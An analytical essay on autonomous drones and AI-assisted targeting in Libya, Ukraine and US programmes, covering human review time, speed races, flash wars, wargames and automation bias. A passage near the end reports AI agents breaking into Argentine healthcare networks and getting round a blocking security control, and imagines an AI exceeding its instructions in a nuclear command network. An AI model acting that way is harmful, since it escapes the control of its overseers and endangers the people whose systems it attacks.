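The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though it had an obvious interest in denying it. The drone was certainly in Libya, since Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remains of one were found there. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opens by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then adds "Or so it would seem". The evidence supports little more than that tentative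 conclusion.

### The V2U and a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Ukraine is better because investigators have been able to take wreckage apart. Bondar said in an earlier GZERO Media interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield there. By April 2026 she had concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

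That drone is the V2U, which carries up to three kilograms of explosive for 40–60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, but still carried a powerful Nvidia computer. The onboard program reportedly uses an image-recognition network to search for targets. Without a link, nobody could have steered or stopped the later drones in flight, but they could have been flying to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. The argument that they selected their own targets therefore depends mostly on their software and how they behaved.

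In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This is Bondar's main example of target selection by a group of drones, but an operator might have redirected the seven, since the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems.

A stronger case came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone came down beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. *The New York Times* investigated. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the newspaper's findings came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, which also relays the findings, reports that people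 sent the drone to the petrol station and the software then selected the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

Investigators found no antennas for remote control, though the drone could have been following a preset route. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted computer module containing pictures of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Reporters saw two drones with Nvidia computers, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. But those two drones came from earlier attacks, in which they had failed to explode, and the experts who interpreted the code were mostly on one side of the war. Bondar said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

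It is unclear how common these drones are. The Insider calls the system experimental, but three days before the attack, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported a claim by a Ukrainian drone specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

Ukraine may also be using drones that attack targets no person has marked. The analyst in the UNIAN report, Dmytro Zhluktenko of the 413th drone regiment, said in August 2026 that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. But an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. It said that some of the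 drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the airfields and probably the types of aircraft, but if that account is right, software may have selected which aircraft some of the drones hit.

### Swarms and other promises

A swarm is a group of drones that divide tasks and adjust to one another without a pilot for each. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine as of March 2025. A fully unmanned attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and drones, but they were not a swarm because people operated them remotely.

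Makers' claims and outside evidence often differ:

| System | Claim or aim | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| V2U groups (Russia) | Six or seven drones fly together and regroup after losses | Observers have seen groups in combat; Bondar infers that the drones recognise each other by painted wing markings, but can't confirm it |
| Grom (Russia) | One large drone directs up to ten small ones | Its maker, Kronshtadt, has advertised this since 2021; CSIS found no sign that anyone has used it |
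| Lancet (Russia) | Hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, a result its maker credits to better guidance | Ukrainian specialists who studied the video think a person was steering |
| ZIR (Ukraine) | To find and attack targets alone in a set zone | The kit can detect and lock on from 1 km; full autonomy was still a goal in 2025 |
| V-BAT with Hivemind (United States) | Navigates without GPS under jamming | In a 2024 trial in Ukraine it located an air-defence battery, which rockets then destroyed |

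Much less is public about American and Chinese weapons that select targets. The American drones in Ukraine have mostly done narrower jobs, such as navigation and lock-on. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but "autonomous" can describe a drone that only navigates by itself. China's forces have not fought a recent war in which others could recover their drones and examine the code.

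The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that machine learning is easiest to put on drones for narrow, predictable tasks such as terminal guidance and target locking. Most of the systems that armed forces have demonstrably used are limited to such tasks. Russia seems to be moving past them with the V2U and the newer Molniya, but these drones rely on cheap software that recognizes a short list of objects and is far from understanding a battle.

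### How these weapons go wrong

Both armies deploy inflatable tanks and false artillery as decoys. CSIS reports that AI can expose decoys, but also that decoys confuse it. Both may be true at different times, since developers retrain their software as the enemy finds new disguises. According to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*, people in Zaporizhzhia have tried disguise too, putting plastic covers at various angles around the gas tanks at petrol stations so that the drones' cameras won't recognise the tanks.

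Changes in the weather cause problems for drones, as they did for Maven. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make cameras less useful, and even good sensors make more errors in cities. An expert quoted by UNN worries about a drone that must fly 200 kilometres alone, because an error on the way could lead it to attack friendly troops or civilians.

Civilian objects that resemble military ones may be the hardest problem, because even a good detector can do badly where real targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches a road with 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones. Its software flags 90% of the military trucks and, wrongly, 10% of the civilian trucks:

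*military trucks flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5*

*civilian trucks flagged: 95 × 0.10 = 9.5*

About two-thirds of the flagged trucks are civilian. The same software would be far safer on a road that only an army uses, so a test in one place doesn't show how safe it is in another. A pilot who marks the target may also be wrong, but can notice a school sign or a line of families leaving town. Pilots vary, but copies of one program are likely to repeat the same mistake.

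Some facts that matter in law may not be visible as a type of object. ZIR's software can identify infantry, civilian cars and tanks, among other things, but CSIS's list of the software's categories does not include soldiers trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect.

Sometimes the software may do exactly what people trained it to do. If the analysis of the Zaporizhzhia drone is right, someone had put propane tanks on its target list, and the drone did not mistake one for a missile launcher. People were standing nearby. A more accurate detector would not have improved that choice of target.

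### The military case, and its critics

Jamming is the most convincing argument for terminal guidance, because a person still picks the target and the drone can keep flying toward it when its signal is jammed. The argument is less convincing for weapons that pick targets themselves. Controlling the drone by cable, or locking on to a target before the drone enters the jammed zone, partly solves the jamming problem and leaves the choice with the pilot. These methods fail on long flights, where the military must weigh the targets it would lose without such weapons against the people they might hit by mistake.

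Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat. Operators can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The case for these weapons is hard to dismiss when the alternative is sending infantry into a field full of drones. But a weapon that protects the attacker's soldiers can shift the risk to civilians near the target, and Russia can protect its soldiers the same way.

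Signal delay is a good reason to let a computer steer a weapon, but it doesn't follow that the computer should also choose the target. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes use the argument that software steers better than people can to justify letting it choose targets too.

Greater accuracy could save money and perhaps lives, since fewer explosives would land away from the target. It could also make attacks cheap enough that commanders order many more of them. The claimed hit rates don't show which effect is larger, because they measure how often weapons hit the selected object, not how often it was the right object.

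The last argument is that the enemy will build these weapons anyway. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, described AI drones as the centre of a new technological race in which Ukraine must not fall behind. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026) is an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law. His company sells the guidance, but he may well be right about the technology, because the computer in the Molniya costs a few hundred dollars and is on general sale. Governments would find it hard to keep such parts from an army that wants them. They could still decide what their own forces put on a drone's target list, and whether a person has to mark the target before the drone dives.

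## How does automation shorten the time for judgement?

A rule that a person must approve each target doesn't set how long that person has to think. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing before a human-rights commission of the US Congress. At the hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether someone who supervises several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge the software.

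Her concern rests on an argument about speed:

1. Software speeds up some stages of the targeting cycle, mainly finding and tracking.
2. People don't review targets any faster than before, so review becomes the slowest stage.
3. In war the faster side has an advantage, so each side wants to speed up whatever is slowest.
4. Armed forces therefore shorten the review or drop it.

The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, even if the premises are true. An armed force with a slow review could instead assign more reviewers or decide that it is already fast enough.

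### When approval becomes the slowest stage

Software has almost certainly sped up the early part of the cycle, though good timings are hard to find. According to MeriTalk, Whitworth, the former head of the NGA, described an exercise in which one unit reported cutting the time from intelligence to attack from hours to minutes. Mysyshyn told Congress much the same about decisions in Ukraine. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an estimate from Manson, the journalist who wrote the book on Maven, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, though it is unclear what "process" covers. None of these accounts is a measurement that outsiders could check.

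Simple arithmetic shows why approval then starts to look slow. Suppose a strike takes an hour, with 50 minutes for finding, fixing and tracking the target and 10 for approval. New software makes the first part ten times faster:

*before: 50 + 10 = 60 minutes*

*after: 5 + 10 = 15 minutes*

Approval used to take a sixth of the total time and now takes two-thirds, although the people who approve targets work as they did before. Better software can save at most another five minutes. A commander who wants to strike in less than ten minutes has to shorten the approval.

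Other stages often take longer than human approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied places where the US military might use decision-support software and found that the main obstacle was access to data. Much of it was in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that only one unit used. Searching for that data can delay a plan before it reaches the approving officer. CSET also notes that planners have for decades prepared daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline. When planning takes three days, or an aircraft needs two hours to reach the target, cutting approval from ten minutes to one makes almost no difference to the total time. Approval is most likely to be the slowest stage when the target is moving and a weapon is already overhead.

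The Pentagon has asked for speed. Its 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, and the 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force with redesigned procedures. The advantage of speed varies a great deal between targets. It can decide whether a gun crew survives, since a crew that has just fired may have only a few minutes to move before the enemy fires back. But there is little to gain from hitting a bridge or an arms factory a few minutes earlier.

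There is less evidence about whether reviews have become shorter. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea of why the software had flagged them. The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names gave a similar account. These two recollections, from different armies, show that very short reviews can happen, but not how common they are.

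### Seventy-two seconds per target

The time available for each review depends on four numbers. If *n* reviewers face *N* recommendations in a period *T*, and *k* of them must look at each one, then:

*time per review = nT ÷ (kN)*

The two best-known figures for Maven are a targeting cell of 20 people and a rate of 1,000 an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

*one reviewer per target: (20 × 3,600) ÷ (1 × 1,000) = 72 seconds*

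*two reviewers per target: (20 × 3,600) ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 36 seconds*

Requiring a second reviewer without adding staff splits the 72 seconds of staff time available for each target between two people, so both opinions will be hastier. A second opinion may still be worth having.

The figures of 20 people and 1,000 recommendations an hour come from separate official statements, and nobody has said that 20 people would have to review that many. Whitworth used the first figure, as Breaking Defense reported, to compare a team at Fort Bragg with the 2,000-person cell of 2003. He gave the second as a goal that Army leaders had for their units.

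Other published rates give very different results. The table assumes the same 20 reviewers, working around the clock and doing nothing else. The number of people who reviewed targets in the war with Iran isn't public, so the last row is only an illustration.

| Rate | Targets per hour | One reviewer each | Two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth's 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | 1.2 minutes | 36 seconds |
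| Manson's 5,000 a day, with language models | 208 | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war with Iran | 42 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |

Not every recommendation has to lead to a strike, and reviewers can spend more time on some than on others. In the first row, the 20 people have 72,000 seconds between them each hour. If they can dismiss 900 recommendations in 20 seconds each, they use 18,000 seconds and have 54,000 left for the other 100, or nine minutes each. This is sensible because an enemy truck they dismiss by mistake can turn up again, but a family killed in a strike they wrongly approved can't be brought back. It works only if a 20-second look is enough to tell which cases are hard.

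Many targets are also prepared long before a war begins. Staff may have studied an air base for months, so on the day of the strike someone only has to check what has changed. The formula then understates the total time people spent on the target. The danger with such targets is instead that the file is years old and nobody has time to notice.

The formula can also be turned round to find how many reviewers a given standard would need. Two reviews of ten minutes each for 1,000 recommendations an hour would take:

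*n = (2 × 1,000 × 10) ÷ 60 ≈ 333 reviewers*

That is a lot of people, but only a sixth of the staff behind the 2003 cell. An army that saves 1,980 posts through automation could reassign some of them to review. If it doesn't, its own staffing decision is partly why reviewers are short of time. But extra reviewers can't extend the deadline when the target is about to move, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in four minutes.

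### The speed race as a game

Even a general who values careful review may worry about an enemy who has dropped it. The table uses game theory to show this worry as a choice between two options. Two rivals, A and B, each either keep full human review or cut it. The first number in each pair is A's result and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
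| **A keeps review** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cuts review** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best if they both keep review, since they make fewer mistakes and neither is slower than the other. The worst result for either side is to keep review while its rival cuts it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Neither side wants to exploit the other, and each will keep review if it is confident enough that its rival will.

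How confident it has to be follows from the numbers. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B keeps review:

*A keeps review: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1*

*A cuts review: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2*

Keeping review is better if *p* is above one-half. Now suppose that being the slower side would mean losing the fleet, so the value of that outcome falls from 1 to −2. The threshold then rises to 0.8. A government might trust its rival in an ordinary dispute but not when defeat looks catastrophic, even though the rival is just as trustworthy.

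Countries would find it hard to trust each other to keep human review of targets, because satellite images can show missile silos but not whether an officer spends ten minutes or ten seconds on a target. A force could also keep review in peacetime and drop it on the first day of a war.

The numbers are invented, and other assumptions would give a different game. If A could win the war outright by cutting review while B kept it, the 3 in the lower left might become a 5. Cutting review would then be better for A whatever B did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance would help. But review also benefits the side that does it by saving ammunition and preventing some attacks on friendly troops. If these benefits are large enough, a side should keep review even if its rival doesn't.

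Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned vehicles even if China refused them or broke its word. The rules were meant to prevent collisions and unwanted escalation. It is doubtful that the same reasoning would hold for target review in the middle of a war, where being slower is a much greater disadvantage.

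Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, rejects the phrase "arms race". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that learns to use the technology best. He is probably right about the spending, but a competition over speed doesn't need much money, since a commander can shorten a review without spending anything.

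### What would a flash war look like?

The game above concerns decisions that generals make in advance. In a "flash war", they have already delegated the shooting, and two automated forces react to each other so quickly that the fighting spreads before anyone understands how it began. Defense One (2015) used the term by analogy with the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market.

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with unmanned boats that are allowed to return fire. One boat turns sharply to avoid driftwood. A rival boat's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack, and the boat fires. The first navy's boats fire back, and others nearby join in. If each reply takes two seconds and a commander needs five minutes to work out what has happened, the boats can exchange 150 replies in that time. Both commanders will then see enemy boats firing on theirs on their screens,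 and each may believe the other side started it.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side's software responds and what it is allowed to attack, not on speed alone. If every shot draws two in return, ten rounds of replies lead to 1,024 shots within 20 seconds, unless the boats run out of ammunition first. If the boats answer only every second shot, the exchange soon dies out. A system that may fire only at incoming missiles gives the enemy little to respond to. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, therefore rates air defences as less likely to cause escalation than offensive systems, though it notes that they can still shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

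On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American institute, attributes the collapse to interactions between trading algorithms and sees the same danger in military AI. The comparison is useful up to a point, since in both cases each program responds to the other side's behaviour without access to its code, and people find out too late to intervene.

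After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which briefly halt trading if the price moves too fast. CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no equivalent. A stock exchange can stop every trader at once, but no authority can do that to two countries at war. If only one side's weapons stop, the other side may use the pause to destroy them, and it might even learn how to trigger the pause deliberately. Unlike a fall in prices, sailors' deaths also can't be reversed.

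Other differences make war look safer than the market. Traders can buy and sell all day at the speed of their computers, but ships and missiles take time to travel, and supplies run out. Scharre considers physical warfare less exposed than cyberwarfare for this reason. A navy can also build a partial circuit breaker by itself, for example by letting each boat fire once in self-defence and requiring a new order before it fires again. The navy could lose boats under such a limit, but the limit would stop a mistake from becoming a battle.

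Some of the danger might arise before anyone has fired. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), argues that a state will fear a sudden attack from a rival whose weapons decide at machine speed. That fear would leave its leaders less time to deliberate and might push them to strike first. Laird also worries that when a government slows its attacks to show that it is ready to talk, software written to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat the lull as a chance to advance. A human commander could make the same mistake, but might consult the capital before acting.

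### Two wargames and what they tested

RAND, an American research institute, tried out some of these ideas in a wargame published in 2020. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and its allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned and hardly depended on the adviser. Japan and the United States then held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players were baffled, and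 the blockade failed.

China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, the fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had gone on, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

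RAND's summary includes the finding that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to see where this happened in the Sasakawa account, in which nobody lost control within seconds. The war grew because the Americans could not interpret the one-ship blockade, and because each side seems to have thought that destroying machines was minor until a crewed submarine got in the way. That is an important risk, but it would exist with slow machines too.

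In the game, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are at the front, which was largely the American and Japanese arrangement. It judged escalation more likely when machines decide and people are at the front, which was closer to the Chinese arrangement. But the American and Japanese side, which was more cautious, lost the initiative, and China chose when to escalate. This is awkward for people who want humans to keep the decisions, because it gives some support to the fear behind the speed race, at least in one game with one group of players.

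CSIS later ran games that were closer to an experiment, which its *Algorithmic Stability* describes. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of experience in national security played a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both faced the same crisis and the same military balance, but only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

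The groups did not differ significantly in their first response to the crisis or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, after Purple had bombed their bases and early-warning radars, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The players who knew about the AI kept to limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

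Some players in these games also wanted to slow operations to make room for diplomacy. In the informed group, some discussed attacking the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, hoping to slow the crisis and give people on both sides a chance to react. The players looked for more time without being told to, which is decent evidence that experienced officials don't simply match their rival's speed.

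CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes too far. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment could not show how players would act in a crisis without it. With 29 players, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The experiment varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how fast it acted. Players could also talk things over in a room, which they could not do in a crisis if the time-compression argument is right. The result does support the worry about trust in the speed race, because uncertainty about the rival's software made the players more aggressive.

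### A cyber intrusion that nobody ordered

A flash war would probably be easier to start on computer networks than at sea. Software can attack a network without waiting for a ship to arrive. The defender may have to let its own software respond, because a person would be too slow to block each step.

There are now some measurements of how quickly AI agents can adapt during an attack. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on attackers who used AI agents to break into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. In one network, a security control blocked an agent's first attempt. The agent switched to a different method 29 seconds later, and within another 17 minutes it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that controls access to the network. CrowdStrike sells protection against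 such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and a military network should be harder to break into than a hospital's. A person had also set the agents to work, so the case is not evidence that an agent would start an attack by itself.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes the more dangerous scenario, in which one country's AI system interferes with the other's nuclear command network. The system may have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else. The government under attack can't tell, and it may have only minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the intrusion.

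Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, one of the experts in the report, describes how automation on both sides could make this worse. In his scenario, one country's defensive AI detects something suspicious and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. Both countries have then suffered real damage, although neither government decided to attack.

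The Argentine case suggests that a victim might not know that an AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because the attackers had left their tools in open directories. A military service would presumably be more careful, so a government that found an intruder in its command network would have to judge from the intruder's behaviour alone. If it asked its rival, the rival might truthfully deny having ordered the intrusion, but a guilty government would also deny it. Jiang and others have proposed a hotline for such cases.

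Still, governments don't have to judge most intrusions within minutes. If a power grid or ministry is hacked, they can spend weeks finding out who did it, and they usually lose little by waiting. Leaders are under real pressure to decide quickly when an intrusion seems to threaten their ability to detect or answer a nuclear attack, because they may fear that missiles are next, and missiles can arrive in less than an hour. The scenario is therefore a good reason to keep automated tools away from nuclear networks, but a weaker reason to think that any fast cyberattack could start a war.

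### Where do the saved minutes go?

Defenders of automation have a good answer to much of this. The same software that speeds up the early stages could leave more time for judgement. Cukor's remark that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it gives a rough idea of how much. In an hour of work on one target, that was 58.2 minutes of assembling and 1.8 of analysis. If software makes the assembling ten times faster, it takes 5.8 minutes, and the staff can use the rest in two ways:

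*one target an hour: 60 − 5.8 ≈ 54 minutes of analysis*

*the same 1.8 minutes of analysis: 60 ÷ (5.8 + 1.8) ≈ 8 targets an hour*

The same program could therefore allow thirty times as much thought about each target, or eight times as many targets with no more thought about each than before. Most armies would probably end up somewhere in between. If Cukor's percentages are roughly right, the old system also seems to have left little time for careful judgement. Critics should therefore compare a 72-second review with what overworked staff managed before, rather than with an ideal review.

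Commanders can also wait. If the software recommends bombing a warehouse, they do not have to bomb it within the hour. They have less freedom to wait when a launcher is about to fire at their troops. Even then, the software may help, because finding the launcher five minutes earlier gives them five more minutes to decide.

Whether a force uses the time automation saves to check targets or to attack more of them depends partly on its supply of weapons. A force with 50 missiles and 5,000 recommended targets has a strong reason to choose carefully. As cheap drones become plentiful, that reason weakens, and a commander may prefer to attack all the doubtful targets instead of studying them.

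Whether automation leaves more time for judgement also depends on what senior officers measure. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led US forces in the Middle East, judged the development team by the efficiency of targeting. That was a reasonable test of whether new software worked, and a better one than whether the developers had kept to their schedule. But staff who know that their superiors count targets per hour will tend to use the time they save on the next target. They will use some of it to check a target again only if someone senior asks how often second checks change decisions, and accepts fewer strikes when they do.

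## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

The value of a second check depends partly on what share of the software's recommendations are wrong. That share can be large for lists of people, because fighters are a small minority of most populations. It was also large for the drone, because most of the trucks on the road were civilian.

In an invented example, 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a city are fighters. A program flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

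*fighters listed: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900*

*civilians listed: 99,000 × 0.01 = 990*

Fewer than half of the people on the list are fighters, because the 1% error rate applies to people who are not fighters, and they outnumber fighters 99 to 1.

Now suppose someone has to approve each name. A careful reviewer rejects 50% of the civilians and, by mistake, 5% of the fighters. A hasty reviewer also rejects 5% of the fighters, but only 10% of the civilians.

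| | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Fighters as a share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Hasty reviewer | 855 | 891 | 49% |
| Careful reviewer | 855 | 495 | 63% |

The hasty review hardly changes the list, even though a person approves every name on it. Even the careful reviewer approves 495 civilians. For nine-tenths of the approved names to be fighters, the reviewer would have to reject about 90% of the civilians.

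Approval helps only if the reviewer uses information the program didn't. A reviewer who sees only the phone records that the program scored will find that the 990 civilians look like fighters, since that is why the program flagged them. A recent photograph or a neighbour's report might show otherwise. Even knowing each person's sex can help. If all the fighters were men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, a reviewer who checked only that would do as well as the careful reviewer, but would still approve 495 civilian men.

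The example also shows why "90% accurate" is ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- The program finds 90% of the fighters, as it does here.
- 90% of the people on the list are fighters. Here the figure is 48%.
- The program is right about 90% of the whole population. Here it is right about 98.9%, and a program that flagged nobody would do slightly better, at 99%.

Anyone who quotes an error rate, including the 10% reported for Lavender, needs to say what it is a percentage of.

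### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to a machine's advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

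People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they become careful as they learn more.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts changes that corrected a mistake together with changes that introduced one. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right when guessing would have got them 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has a good reason to listen to a program, especially one described as extensively tested.

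For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and analyzed the rounds with wrong AI advice separately. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4–12% and 15–21%, do not overlap.

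The cadets' training may partly explain this encouraging result, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers from a single American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, though the estimates adjust for this.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much more common error than trust. This figure looks unreliable. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice:

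*702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580 rounds with AI advice*

Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted a person's first answer in only about half of these, or 790. The study describes an analysis limited to such contradictions, yet it counts 1,592 rounds, so it seems to have included rounds in which the AI and the person agreed. If so, many people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer. The rates for wrong advice would also be too low, since the AI could not lead people into a mistake they had already made.

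Neither experiment closely resembles an officer approving strikes in a war. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with sergeants and mid-career officers. The advice was a single label, friend or enemy, whereas a language model can add several paragraphs of plausible reasons. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who uses Maven sees the software's yellow box first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent opinion. On the other hand, an officer who knows that people may die might check much more carefully than someone filling in a survey.

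### When do people trust the software too much?

Enough experience helps, and so does skill at the task itself. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who identified none correctly. A force that lets its analysts' skills decline because software does the work may therefore weaken the human check on that software.

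In the harder rounds, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. These rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still being tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but a reviewer usually has to take the developer's or the commander's word for it.

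More accurate software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people miss more errors when a program is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one program makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 60, while a better program makes 20 and reviewers catch only 4. The better program is still safer, because 16 errors get through instead of 40. But its reviewers catch a fifth of the errors instead of three-fifths, so a government that cites them as its safeguard is relying on a weak check.

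Too many warnings can have a similar effect. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, describes a medical machine that kept stopping with unclear error messages. Operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes dozens of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses. People reviewing targets in military software could start pressing an approval button just as automatically if they almost never have a reason to refuse.

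Explanations seem to help only when they prompt people to check the evidence. According to research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the intercepted call, with a warning that the translation is uncertain, gives a reviewer something to check, whereas a note saying "matches known militant pattern" does not.

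### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The investigations are unusually informative about what the operators could have known.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, when they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

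The Patriot system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American investigators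 found that the crew had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

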